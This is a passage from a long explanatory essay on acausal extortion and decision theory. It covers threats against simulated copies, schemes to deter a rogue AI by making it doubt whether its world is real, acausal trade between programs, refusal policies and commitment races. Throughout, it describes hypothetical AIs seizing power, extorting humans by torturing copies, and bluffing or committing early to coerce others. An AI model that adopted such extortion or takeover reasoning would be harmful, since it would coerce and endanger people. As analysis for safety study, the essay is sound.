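Neither choice is better in both rows. The argument works for someone who cares more about the outside world than about his own pain. One LessWrong user took this position in a discussion of a similar threat, writing that she would put up with the torture for the sake of the version of her whose decision mattered. A copy that shared the original's goals would agree with her. A selfish Dave's copies have no such reason to accept the torture, since they are selfish too.

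Another proposal is to make friendly copies. Dave promises that if people ever build a superintelligent AI that shares their values, he will ask it to run many more copies of him in this conversation, and to give each copy that refuses a surprise party and then a blissful life. If there are *m* of these copies and each gains R, Dave should release the boxed AI only when *n*D > S + *m*R. A civilisation with the resources of a galaxy could run far more copies than a boxed AI with limited hardware. But if an hour of torture is as bad as a thousand hours of bliss are good, and all the copies live equally long, offsetting the threat takes a thousand friendly copies for each tortured one. Dave also has to allow for the chance that nobody ever builds the friendly AI, or that it can't recreate the conversation accurately.

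One participant suggested a threat that doesn't require the AI to copy its keeper. The AI says that if the keeper refuses, it will create millions of other beings, put each through a similar conversation, and torture them all whatever they answer. A listener who says no is either the keeper or someone who exists only because the keeper refused, so she can infer that the real keeper said no. She is then almost certainly one of the beings awaiting torture. If she says yes, there is still a chance that the AI never made them.

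Under CDT, she should refuse, since her answer can't change who she is. Under EDT, the result depends on how she assigns probabilities to who she might be. Suppose that half of all listeners agree to release the AI, independently of one another. If she asks first whether the other beings exist and then which person she is, her chance of being doomed is about one in three if she agrees and almost 100% if she refuses, so agreeing is much better news. But if she gives equal weight to every possible listener, the chance is almost 100% whichever answer she gives. Her answer is then no evidence about her fate, and she has no reason to release the AI.

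### Being a copy and surviving as one

A threat against copies can also influence a target who does not care about them and does not suspect that she is already one. She might believe that someone will make a copy of her after she dies, that she will survive as that copy, and that whatever happens to it will happen to her.

Dr. Evil can worry that he is Dup without a theory of personal identity, as long as he accepts that whoever is reading the message will feel what happens to that person in ten minutes. Suppose instead that a woman does something in 2030 that offends an AI built long after her death, and the AI tortures a copy of her that remembers her whole life. In 2030 she knows she is not the copy, because the copy will remember dying and she doesn't. The threat gives her a selfish reason to behave differently only if the copy's suffering will be her own.

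On one view, a person survives only as long as her living brain does, so she has no selfish reason to fear what happens to the copy. Others think she survives wherever her memories and character do. But if the AI makes two copies, both have an equal claim to be her, and they can't both be her because they are two different people. The philosopher Derek Parfit answered that strict identity isn't what matters, and that being mentally continuous with a future person could give her nearly as much reason for concern as being that person would.

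*The Hour I First Believed* speculates that two identical copies might be a single consciousness running in two places. An AI could then capture a living person by running a million identical copies and gradually making them different from the original, until almost all of the person was inside the simulation. If it started the copies at the moment of death, there would be no break. A reader objected that, on this view, making an exact replica on the moon of someone on Earth would instantly halve the consciousness of the person on Earth.

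Another reader, a doctoral student in neuroscience, thought that if consciousness is information, a person has as much reason to care about a copy as about their own future self. Someone else replied that he cares about his future self because he will become that person, whereas he will never have a copy's experiences. This reply is most convincing when the original and the copy are both alive. After the original has died, the copy is the only living candidate to be the person's future self, and the disagreement is harder to settle.

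Arguments about future punishment, such as the one LessWrong's wiki describes under *Roko's basilisk*, usually depend on a person surviving as a copy. People who live to see the punishing AI could suffer in person, but anyone who dies first has nothing to fear for herself unless she would survive as the copy. A copy that the AI pieced together from records would lack many of her memories.

The AI could avoid the question of survival by replaying the year 2030. If it simulated the woman at the moment of her decision, she might already be in the simulation, like Dup in the replica battlestation. But it would have to reproduce her surroundings as well as her mind, closely enough that she noticed nothing wrong.

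### Turning the device on an AI

People could also try to make an AI doubt whether it is the original. Rolf Nelson proposed this in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. In his scenario, people in 2040 build either a friendly AI or a rogue one whose only goal is to calculate a number, C, to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI is about to turn the whole Earth into computers to do this, which would kill everyone.

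Nelson plans to make a public promise now. If the friendly AI comes first, he will ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals and the same evidence about the world. He will let the copy finish C if it reforms, but switch it off before then if it tries to destroy humanity. A real rogue AI that has read the whole internet will know about the promise and won't be able to tell whether it is the copy.

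A participant in a later LessWrong discussion worked out when the plan succeeds. Let *b* be the AI's chance of finishing C if it takes over the Earth, *g* its chance if it leaves people alone, and *s* its credence that it is in a simulation. If it tries to take over, it finishes C only if it isn't in a simulation, so it should leave people alone when *g* > *b*(1 − *s*). If *b* is 99% and *g* is 90%, it should leave people alone if it thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that it is in a simulation.

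Whether the AI would leave the Earth alone depends partly on its goal. C has the same value whether a computer calculates it inside a simulation or outside one, but an AI that wants paperclips may not count simulated ones. Calculating C is also a task that ends, while an AI that always wants more has more to lose by leaving the Earth alone.

Nelson noticed the resemblance to Dr. Evil's case and wrote in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) that he didn't believe Elga would really surrender. The same blog lists reasons why an AI might be immune to the plan. For example, it might destroy the world before thinking about simulations, or its makers might have built in the belief that its world is real. It might also want something it defines as outside any simulation, or follow EDT and make many simulations of itself. Nelson thought the plan was unlikely to succeed but worth trying given the stakes.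 *Message to Any Future AI* takes his idea further, arguing to the AI itself that it is probably in a simulation that tests how it treats people.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) replaces the punishment with a reward. It proposes that if humanity builds an AI that shares its values and spreads through the universe, humanity should run many simulations of civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. If the AI in one of them seizes power but spares the people on Earth, the simulators give it ten real planets. To qualify, it must also change its own code so that it will leave those people in peace for at least a billion years, and do so before it is clever enough to investigate whether its world is real. An AI that harms people, or investigates before changing its code, gets at best a computer to run on.

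An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible gives up one planet by sparing the Earth if its world is real, and gains ten if its world is simulated. It should accept the deal if it puts the chance that it is simulated above one in eleven. This calculation leaves out delay. If sparing people slows the AI's expansion into space by a year, some galaxies will drift permanently out of reach. Matolcsi puts this loss at no more than a hundred-millionth of what the AI could otherwise reach, and would offer the AI more to make up for it.

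Nate Soares, a critic of such schemes, doubts that humanity would have enough resources for them. He argues that if its survival depended on 75 lucky coin flips, only about one world in 4 × 10²² would have any survivors, and they couldn't buy a single star for all the other worlds. Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better. He also argues that when the AI estimates who might be simulating it, it should consider all civilisations roughly like this one, including better organised ones. But he accepts that an AI might ignore the argument, or kill a great many people while taking over.

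The default explains why Matolcsi's proposal is an offer and the message to Dr. Evil is a threat. The Force would not have made Dup if it had no hope of influencing Dr. Evil, and torturing Dup leaves him far worse off than if he had never existed. In Matolcsi's plan, the simulators would also have made no AI by default, but an AI that refuses the deal can still live on a server, and he insists that every simulated being should end up glad to have been created. By the same test, Nelson's plan is closer to an offer than his talk of punishment suggests. In a world where the friendly AI came first, nobody would have worked out C by default. The copy gets what it wants if it behaves, and C simply remains unfinished if it doesn't.

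An agent that refuses all extortion can therefore still accept Matolcsi's deal. But the simulators give up ten planets every time a simulated AI accepts, whereas a threat that always works takes almost no resources. Matolcsi admits that the deal is a bad bargain for anyone who only wants as much happiness in the universe as possible.

The AI also has to believe that the civilisation simulating it would reward it as promised. Any civilisation rich enough to give away planets has already survived, and rewarding a simulated AI can't rescue people in a world where a real one took over. Matolcsi has promised to contribute to the reward from his own share of the future's resources, and he wrote his post mainly so that such an AI might one day read it.

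## Extortion between agents that never interact

The Philosophy Defense Force has to send Dr. Evil a message, and Matolcsi's offer works only on an AI that knows about it. In acausal extortion, neither side sends a message, so the target has to infer the threat by modeling the extortionist, and the extortionist has to predict the target's response by modeling the target.

### Cooperation without contact

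The same idea can also explain how strangers who can't communicate might help each other. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts from a game that Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Hofstadter writes to 20 people, who must each reply with C or D without consulting the others. Replying C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and replying D gives the player $5. In one version, he also tells them that all 20 think in similar ways about odd problems like this one.

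Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by choosing D. But everyone gets $38 if they all choose C, and only $5 if they all choose D. Oesterheld recommends C, because a player who reasons her way to C should expect more of the others to have done the same. The players don't have to be very alike. Suppose that choosing C instead of D raises her estimate of each other player's chance of choosing C by *d*. She then expects 19 × $2 × *d* more from them and gives up $5, so C is better when *d* is above 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. A follower of CDT still chooses D, as in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, because her choice has no effect on anyone else's.

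Oesterheld applies this to agents so far apart that no signal could pass between them. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live where there is hardly any left. She can do one more unit of good by her own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who value art and science. Elsewhere, an art lover whose world has plenty of art and a great deal of suffering faces the opposite choice. If they reason alike, each can expect to gain by helping the other's cause.

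These two need only a rough idea of how agents like themselves think, but a bargain with one particular partner requires more knowledge. LessWrong's page *Acausal trade* explains that such partners must be able to predict each other very well, because they can't rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. One of them may even live in the other's future.

An agent can predict another by simulating it, but if each simulates the other, the simulations never end. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) avoids this with a device that runs simulations inside simulations and eventually makes one pair of agents act without first watching a simulation. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another. Both players can gain if the only obstacle to cooperation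 is that the simulated player might not be trustworthy, but in some other games the option to simulate leaves both worse off.

Programs that can read each other's source code can use proofs instead. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes CliqueBot, which cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, so even an extra space makes it defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a less strict program, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other cooperates.

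Duclaux and colleagues also tested programs that had only partial information about their opponents. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. But a program that can verify promises to cooperate can also check whether a threat of retaliation is real.

### From a promise to a threat

In the usual example of an acausal threat, Alice is the target and Bob is an AI that will start running after she dies. Alice knows Bob's source code. She can leave him $100,000 in her will or leave him nothing. Bob will be able to look up what she did, and he can spend $1,000 to do something she would hate, such as torturing a copy of her.

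In the simplest version, Bob's code contains a fixed rule to punish Alice if she leaves him nothing. If she is certain that Bob will exist, she can read the rule and know what will happen if she refuses, even though Bob has never sent her anything. But someone has to write the rule, and programmers who write it after Alice's death gain no more from punishing her than Bob does. If they write it while she is alive and make sure that she reads it, they have contacted her, and this is ordinary extortion. The case is harder if Bob decides for himself whether to punish her.

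If Bob follows CDT, he won't torture a copy of Alice. By the time he can act, she has either left him the money or not, and torturing the copy would cost him $1,000 without changing her will. Alice sees this in his code and leaves him nothing.

Being able to rewrite himself doesn't help Bob. He has a reason to become an agent who carries out threats, because that may affect how others treat him from then on, but it can't affect Alice's decision, which is already in the past. The LessWrong user Tailcalled made this argument to another user, Horosphere, who discusses it in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*. There is an exception if Alice predicts Bob by running an exact copy of him, which no human could do. Bob then can't tell whether he is the copy. If he is, his decision does affect what Alice does, so even a follower of CDT might choose to punish.

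A Bob who follows a logical decision theory treats Alice's accurate prediction of him as another instance of his own reasoning. He therefore compares whole policies:

| Bob's policy | What Alice predicts | What Alice does | Bob's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish if she leaves nothing | Punishment if she refuses | Leaves the money | $100,000 |
| Never punish | No punishment | Leaves nothing | $0 |

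Punishing looks like the better policy, and if it works, Bob never has to spend the $1,000. But if Alice predicts the punishment and still leaves him nothing, punishing her would cost Bob $1,000 for no return. He would do it only if his decision theory is updateless, meaning that he sticks to the policy that looked best before he learned what she had done.

The table also assumes that Alice gives in to any punishment she predicts. If she refuses regardless, a policy of punishing her costs Bob $1,000, while leaving her alone costs him nothing. A logical decision theory therefore allows Bob to carry out the threat, but he has a reason to do so only if Alice would pay. Whether she can become someone who wouldn't depends on how well a commitment to refuse works. In Roko's 2010 scenario, a future AI is in Bob's position and the people who might have funded it are in Alice's.

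### What acausal extortion requires

Alice's situation is unusually convenient for an extortionist, because the story simply grants that she knows Bob will exist and has read his code. For a threat like this to work outside the story, five things have to be true:

1. The threatener exists, or will exist.
2. The target understands it well enough to know what it demands and how it treats refusal.
3. The threatener understands the target well enough to know how she responds to the threat.
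4. The target's choice depends on what the threatener will really do, and not only on what she believes it will do.
5. The target cares about the harm.

A human can only guess whether a particular threatener will ever exist. Some people who worry about acausal extortion argue that a big enough universe contains every possible threatener, but it would then also contain every possible rival that would punish people for obeying that threatener. Advanced AIs might make better estimates, since they may know more about physics and about which kinds of mind tend to arise, but they would still be estimating because they couldn't observe each other.

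The target of such a threat would have trouble working out what the extortionist demands. One LessWrong user feared an alien who controls a powerful AI and simulates people on Earth. Asked what the alien wanted, the user said it could be anything, even a choice of ice cream flavour that would somehow serve the alien's ends later. Another user replied that the alien can't coerce people who don't know what it wants. Someone in a related discussion suggested looking for hints, but an alien with no link to Earth can't send any to the person there. If the simulated copy receives a hint, the copy's experience no longer matches the original's. The copy then knows that it is in a simulation, and the alien is threatening it directly.

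The target must also predict how the threatener will respond to a refusal. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), by the LessWrong moderator Raemon, argues that vaguely imagining a future AI is very different from simulating one in enough detail to make a specific deal with it. Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain before attempting such a deal.

Horosphere objects that a human needs to understand only the part of the AI's reasoning that determines whether it punishes, which might be simple. A weak chess player can't foresee a strong program's moves, but still knows that the program will generally give up a pawn to save a queen. This is reasonable as a point about general preferences, but strong programs sometimes sacrifice a queen, and a weak player can't predict when. Similarly, a human may be able to follow one argument for punishing people without knowing what else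 a superintelligence would weigh against it.

Two AIs that can read each other's code have a much better chance. But the existing proofs concern small programs in simple games, and finding proofs about a large AI might take an impractical amount of computation.

A future AI can model a human more easily than the human can model it, but it needs to know more than what the person did. Someone who never thought of the threat did not refuse it, and punishing her gives the AI no leverage over anyone like her. Bank records show that a person gave no money, but not why. If she wrote down her thoughts, they are better evidence, though they may still not be enough to predict how she would have acted if the AI's policy had been different. An AI target could be far more exposed, because anyone with a complete archive of its code and memory can rerun it and see how it responds.

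Humans can easily meet the last condition. Alice may care about copies, or about strangers whom Bob could hurt instead, or she may expect to survive as the copy. If none of these is true, she has nothing to fear from an AI that starts running after her death. What an AI target cares about depends on the goals its makers gave it.

### Why Bob would rather bluff

The remaining condition, that Alice's choice depends on Bob's real policy, is the hardest to meet, because Bob does best if Alice expects a punishment that he never carries out. If she believes that he will punish her and leaves him the money, he gains $100,000 whether or not her belief is true. If she leaves him nothing, he saves $1,000 by not punishing her.

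*Worrying less about acausal extortion* reprints a 2014 statement in which Yudkowsky made this objection, comparing the extortion to a prisoner's dilemma. Each player would most like to defect while the other cooperates in the mistaken belief that cooperation is mutual. The players need very strong knowledge of each other to rule that out. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they were trying to.

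Bob can't show Alice evidence that he would carry out his threat, as an ordinary threatener could by showing the target a timer wired to a button or pointing to people it has already punished. Her belief comes entirely from her own model of him, so he has a reason to punish only if that model would have been different had he been a bluffer.

As before, let G be what Bob gains if Alice pays and C what it costs him to punish her. Let *p* be the chance that she pays if he really punishes refusals, and *b* the chance that she pays if he only bluffs. Punishing earns him *p*G − (1 − *p*)C on average, and bluffing earns him *b*G. Punishing is the better policy only when

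(*p* − *b*)G > (1 − *p*)C.

If Alice can't tell a Bob who punishes from a Bob who bluffs, *p* equals *b* and the left side is zero. Bob should then bluff, no matter how much he wants the money. Alice can work this out too, so she has no reason to believe the threat.

The argument is weaker when punishment is cheap. Suppose Alice is very unlikely to pay in either case. Then *p* has to exceed *b* by about one percentage point if punishing her costs $1,000, but only by about 0.003 percentage points if it costs $3. With the $3 punishment, Bob could have a reason to punish Alice even if she is only slightly able to tell whether he would really punish her.

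In the forum discussions, Raemon recalled someone with a similar worry asking Nate Soares whether a superintelligence could really bring the chance that punishing a person was worthwhile below something like one in 10²⁴. Soares said flatly that it could, because it would know that the person couldn't tell what it would do. A human who imagines a future AI imagines the same thing whether the real one will punish or is bluffing.

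Horosphere replies that under a logical decision theory, the human's guess and the AI's decision might both come from the same simple argument. The AI could try to cheat by running through that argument in a sealed-off part of its mind and ignoring the conclusion. But if it can rationally ignore the conclusion, Horosphere says, the human was wrong to find the argument sound. Horosphere thereby concedes a good deal to the sceptics, because humans can easily be wrong about which arguments a much cleverer mind would accept, and the AI can exploit such a mistake without punishing anybody.

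Yudkowsky allows that two advanced AIs might be able to rule out bluffing if they knew each other well enough and badly wanted to cooperate. When both hope for cooperation, each wants the other to see its real policy, but a target of extortion has no such motive. If Alice works hard to find out whether Bob is bluffing, she only gives him a reason not to bluff. She does better not to look, like someone invited to inspect a threatener's code. An AI might still gain this knowledge by accident, for instance while modelling distant agents to trade with them.

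### Threateners with opposite demands

If Alice still thinks Bob might be real and might mean his threat, she should also consider Carol, an equally hypothetical AI that hates Bob and punishes anyone who helps him. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* compares this to the best-known problem with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The problem is that any number of gods are possible, they want different things, and nobody can tell in advance which one to please.

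Let *r* be Alice's chance of being punished if she refuses Bob's demand, *c* her chance of being punished if she complies, and H the harm. Her reason to comply is worth

(*r* − *c*)H,

and she should comply only if that is more than compliance costs her.

Suppose the punishment would be as bad for her as losing $10 million, and she thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that Bob will inflict it if she refuses. If she ignores Carol, complying is worth $1,000 to her. Now suppose she also thinks there is a 0.9 in 10,000 chance that Carol will punish her for complying. The difference between the two chances is one in 100,000, so complying is worth only $100, and she should refuse if Bob wants $500. If she thinks Carol is more likely than Bob to punish her, complying makes her prospects worse even if it is free.

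This did not reassure the user who feared the alien, because with many rival threateners, one might be punished whatever one does. But if *r* and *c* are equal, however high they are, Alice gains nothing by complying, just as a family gains nothing by paying a ransom that doesn't make the hostage safer. Bob then has no leverage over her and, if he understands this, no reason to threaten her.

Defenders of the threat answer that Bob and Carol don't have to balance exactly. Almost any AI could pursue its goals better if it existed, so there may be more possible AIs that would punish people for not helping to create them than AIs that would punish people for helping. Horosphere adds that the best-known version of the threat could serve as a focal point, an option that separate agents settle on because it stands out. A very small imbalance can be enough if the harm is enormous. If the punishment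 is as bad as losing $1 quadrillion, a difference of one in a trillion between *r* and *c* is worth $1,000.

But possible AIs that all want to exist don't all demand the same thing. They are rivals, because anything that makes one of them more likely to take control of the future makes the others less likely to. A user called Interstice argued that humans therefore can't know which threatener to obey. Horosphere answered that AIs clever enough to extort people without contact should also be clever enough to settle their differences, and might act as a bloc. AIs that value human welfare, or that want to discourage extortion in general, could also form a bloc, and nobody knows which bloc would be stronger.

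Alice's uncertainty about the probabilities is much larger than any small difference between them. If she knows only that *r* and *c* each lie between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and the harm is $10 million, then complying could be worth anything from −$9,900 to $9,900.

If she averages over everything she doesn't know, she may still get a number slightly above zero, and a large enough H can turn that into an overwhelming reason to comply. She is then in much the same position as the victim of Pascal's mugging, except that the mugger told his victim what he wanted. The responses to Pascal's mugging also apply here, with the same drawbacks.

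Two advanced AIs might be able to estimate *r* and *c* well enough to know which is larger. The problem of opposite demands therefore protects humans mainly because they know so little.

### Acausal normalcy

These examples all involve one target and one or two threateners. Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about when programs that read each other's code will cooperate, thinks this framing is wrong. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he argues that distant civilisations would care less about individual deals than about norms that nearly all of them could accept.

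Critch first explains how two civilisations would reach agreement. In the usual story, civilisation A simulates B, which is simulating A, and so on. Critch thinks each would need far less computation to write out an argument about the other. Such arguments can refer to each other without going on forever, which he illustrates with Payor's lemma, a result in logic.

Let *x* be the statement "both civilisations keep the norm". Suppose each can verify that they both follow this rule: keep the norm if there is a proof that *x* is true if it is provable. The reasoning then goes as follows:

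1. Anyone who has a proof of *x* can easily turn it into a proof of the weaker statement "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true".
2. Under the rule, a proof of that weaker statement makes both civilisations keep the norm, so *x* is true.
3. Putting these together, if *x* is provable, then *x* is true.
4. The steps so far prove the very statement that the rule asks for. Both civilisations can find this proof, so both keep the norm.

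Neither agent has to simulate the other. Critch compares this to moral philosophy, in which people ask what everyone who thought about a question would agree to.

Critch also claims that a civilisation gains more by producing things that many others value than by looking for a partner who wants, say, paperclips. Civilisations can also refuse certain kinds of deal, much as countries use embargoes, which gives each some influence on what all of them tolerate. He guesses that the most widely shared norms are about respecting boundaries, such as a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard or a national border. On a cosmic scale, one such norm might be that aliens should get humanity's consent before they visit Earth.

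If Critch is right, most civilisations probably agree to oppose extortion. Bob would have to consider how every other agent capable of modelling him would respond to an extortionist, as well as whether Alice would give in. He would therefore have something to lose, much as Alice risked retaliation in the button example. This also gives worried people a more realistic picture to consider than a single hostile AI. However, Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms, and he points out that humans often treat each other badly despite having norms of their own.

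One reader doubted that proofs were the right model, because they are so hard to find and the known results barely extend beyond toy games. Another expected civilisations to run some simulations anyway, since simulations and proofs can complement each other. A third asked why civilisations would agree on norms when they could merge their goals into one and pursue that. Critch replied that they would first have to agree on how to merge, and on what to do about a civilisation that exaggerated its wishes to get a larger share. He thinks those are questions about boundaries too.

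The more serious objections for Alice concern who gets a say in the norms. If most civilisations lose control of the AIs they build, those AIs might make up most of the society that sets the norms. One commenter pointed out that more powerful agents need less cooperation from others, though even a very powerful agent can't rule out a stronger one. The norms might also leave humans out. People mostly exclude animals from their own bargains, and Horosphere suggests that superintelligent AIs might likewise exclude beings too simple for acausal reasoning. Another reader wondered whether humanity's treatment of animals had already marked it as a civilisation that doesn't cooperate.

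Critch's argument is therefore better evidence about how advanced civilisations would treat each other than about how they would treat humans. But it still makes one part of the standard story less plausible, because an AI that extorts people would probably have other powerful agents to worry about.

### The search for a decisive argument

Horosphere's exchanges with other LessWrong users in 2025 and 2026 began with the question of whether there was a single clear reason to dismiss acausal extortion, more persuasive than the usual reasons for not paying Pascal's mugger.

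Some people answered that humans can't model a superintelligence well enough, and others that nobody can know which threatener to obey. One user wrote that whether the extortion works is a choice rather than a fact, because only people who act on such threats create an incentive to make them. Another put the number of agents one might deal with at 10¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make any one of them so improbable that thinking about it isn't worth the effort. Horosphere objected that this treats every possible agent as equally likely, when an AI that humans build on Earth is much more likely than most.

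In a follow-up post, Horosphere considers the counterarguments and finds none of them decisive. One objection is that torturing copies would use too many resources, and Horosphere replies that the AI could decide to do it only in a randomly chosen fraction of the possible worlds in which it exists. Another is that a friendlier superintelligence might retaliate, depriving the extortionist of a millionth of the space it could otherwise control. To be worthwhile, extortion would then have to make the extortionist's existence more likely by at least that much. Horosphere thinks it might, but doesn't estimate how large the effect would be.

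The post concludes that someone who has already thought deeply about the threat should give in to it, because even a 0.1% chance that the threatener is real is too high to ignore. This doesn't follow, because that chance gives no information about the difference between *r* and *c* and doesn't show that the threatener would punish anyone rather than bluff. Horosphere later wrote that no very powerful counterargument had turned up in the months since the question, and guessed that nobody knew of one.

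That is probably correct as a statement about every possible pair of agents, since two AIs that could read each other's code might meet all five conditions. But the lack of a single agreed argument is weak evidence that humans are vulnerable. The extortion requires all five conditions, so people can be right to dismiss it even if they disagree about which one fails. Humans fall far short on at least two of them, since they can't predict a superintelligence's policy and their choices don't depend on what that policy is.

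One reply to the follow-up post proposed a more rigorous test, which was to try to write a program that reasons its way into believing that a distant agent is blackmailing it, and then check each step. The program would have to justify both believing that the blackmailer exists and letting that agent, out of all the possible ones, affect its decision. Horosphere gave two reasons for not having tried anything similar. The first was that a decision would depend on how common different kinds of possible world are, so no single example could settle it. The second was that working through the details might lead to deeper entanglement.

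A reader of Raemon's post agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried about what would happen once advanced AI exists, whether or not it shares human values. An AI acting on humanity's behalf might be able to model distant agents accurately, and they might be able to model it. Human ignorance would then no longer protect people, and the AI would need a sound policy for responding to threats. The reader thought people probably couldn't solve the relevant philosophical problems in the near future without a superintelligence's help, and wanted AIs whose philosophical ability keeps pace with their other skills, so that they can correct their users' mistakes instead of deferring to them.

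## Refusing to give in: how the policy works and where it fails

The simplest policy against extortion is never to give in. In the 2010 LessWrong discussion of Armstrong's boxed AI, one participant wrote, "I ignore all threats of blackmail, but respond to offers of positive-sum trades" (trades that benefit both sides). The participant thought this was obviously right but didn't know how to derive it, because the decision theory it relied on was unfinished. People at the Singularity Institute, the research organisation Yudkowsky had co-founded, once wrote on a whiteboard that it "does NOT negotiate with counterfactual terrorists".

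### Why nobody threatens a known refuser

Suppose Alice is deciding whether to wire her button to a timer that only Bob's payment can stop. Once she has wired it, she can't back down, so there are three possible endings:

```
Alice leaves the button alone      Alice $10,000   Bob $10,000
Alice wires the button
  ├── Bob pays                     Alice $11,000   Bob  $9,000
  └── Bob refuses                  Alice  $9,500   Bob      $0
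```

If the timer is running, Bob keeps $9,000 by paying and nothing by refusing. If Alice expects him to pay, she gains $1,000 by wiring the button. If she expects him to refuse, wiring it would cost her $500, so she leaves it alone and Bob keeps all his money without ever having to refuse.

The policy is hard to keep if Alice wires the button anyway. A follower of CDT pays, since refusing can't unwire the button. A follower of EDT would have been glad to learn beforehand that he was a refuser, because people rarely threaten refusers. But once he has seen the timer, refusing is only a sign that he is about to lose everything, so he pays too. An updateless agent refuses because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned of the threat. Bob also refuses if he follows functional decision theory, provided Alice's prediction was accurate enough.

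How accurate it must be depends on the stakes. Let *e* be the chance that a threatener wrongly expects a refuser to pay, D the demand and H the harm if the threatener carries out the threat. A known refuser loses *e*H on average and a known payer loses D, so refusing is the better policy when

*e* < D/H.

For Bob, D/H is 10%. If Alice misjudges refusers more often than that, he would do better as a known payer, at least if paying her doesn't attract other extortionists.

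Followers of CDT can prepare by making it harder for themselves to pay. Bob could put his money in a trust that takes a month to release it, or publicly vow never to pay, so that paying would damage his reputation.

### Schwarz's one-dollar case

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his examples, an extortionist knows a secret that would ruin someone and wants a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. The extortionist predicts people extremely well, though not perfectly, and the target is sure that nothing like this will ever happen to her again. Under functional decision theory, she should refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because she has already received the demand and can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither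 side can prove its case from neutral premises.

The example is less damaging than it looks, because functional decision theory doesn't always recommend refusing. If ruin is as bad for her as losing $1 million, refusing is the better policy only if the extortionist misjudges fewer than one refuser in a million. With a less accurate extortionist, the theory would also recommend paying the dollar. But Schwarz's objection still holds when the extortionist is accurate enough for the theory to recommend refusing, because someone who refuses will occasionally lose everything to save $1.

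Schwarz also questions the claim that agents who follow functional decision theory do better than others. They may face fewer threats, but those who do face one do worse than a follower of causal decision theory, who pays. Someone might also seek out followers of functional decision theory and offer them only bad options. He adds that agents who follow the theory must imagine that a mathematical function had a different output from its real one, and that nobody has a good account of how to reason from such an impossible assumption.

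Schwarz's alternative is to change what the target wants. A proud man who would rather expose his own secret than let an extortionist profit will refuse even if he follows CDT, and anyone who knows this will leave him alone. This works less well against simulated hostages. If paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $10,000, a vengeful target refuses only if defying the threatener is worth more than $9,000 to him. The threatener can overcome his pride by adding hostages, unless he cares more about revenge than about any number of victims.

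### When both sides refuse to budge

The game tree assumes that Alice adapts to Bob. She could instead bind herself to punish every refusal, whoever the target is, and leave Bob to adapt to her. Suppose each can predict the other perfectly:

| | Bob always refuses | Bob pays anyone certain to punish him |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice punishes every refusal** | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 |
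| **Alice threatens only people who will pay** | Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 |

If Bob always refuses, Alice does best to threaten only people who will pay, but if Alice punishes every refusal, Bob does best to pay. Both arrangements are stable, and perfect prediction doesn't determine which one they end up in. This is why *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution.

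Some considerations favour the target. Potential targets can band together, as Baumann suggests, while extortionists compete with each other for their victims' money. An updateless agent might also reason that, before it knew its own position, it was as likely to face threats as to make them. If its choice is closely enough linked to other agents' choices, it may decide never to extort anyone, even when it could profit.

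Threats are more profitable when hostages are cheap. If tormenting a copy costs $3 and the demand is $1,000, then by the threat inequality, punishing every refusal is profitable if about three targets in a thousand pay. Even if Bob never pays, that won't stop the threatener, because the few who do pay cover the cost of punishing everyone who refuses.

### Commitment races

If the more stubborn side wins, both sides have a reason to become stubborn first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, describes this danger among agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and not retaliate, and they submit to anyone who has credibly threatened them.

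His simplest example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it in time, but if both do so at once, they crash. The race to commit needn't take place in ordinary time. An agent loses if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, so thinking about an opponent can be a disadvantage. Agents therefore have a reason to commit early, when they know least.

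Even commitments that look purely defensive can cause a war. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but use different standards of fairness. Suppose they are dividing 100 planets. The first AI values every planet equally, and the second has no use for more than 50. One standard, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of their gains and gives them 50 planets each. Another, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each AI the same fraction of the most it could hope for, which is about 67 planets for the first and 33 for the second. If the first AI has committed to fight for 67 planets and the second for 50, they will fight, and each will think the other started it.

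Kokotajlo argues that such disasters could be more common among AIs than among people, who seldom ruin themselves over threats, because an AI that can rewrite its own code can bind itself more firmly than a person can. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily couldn't make herself do it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem, but he thinks they could matter even more than giving AI the right values.

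Yudkowsky disagrees in a comment that LessWrong's wiki reproduces under *Roko's basilisk*. He argues that these races happen only between agents who act like idiots when they meet an apparently committed opponent. In his view, a sensible agent would give the same answer whether the opponent had committed early, late or not at all, so the opponent would gain nothing by committing early.

### Giving in some of the time

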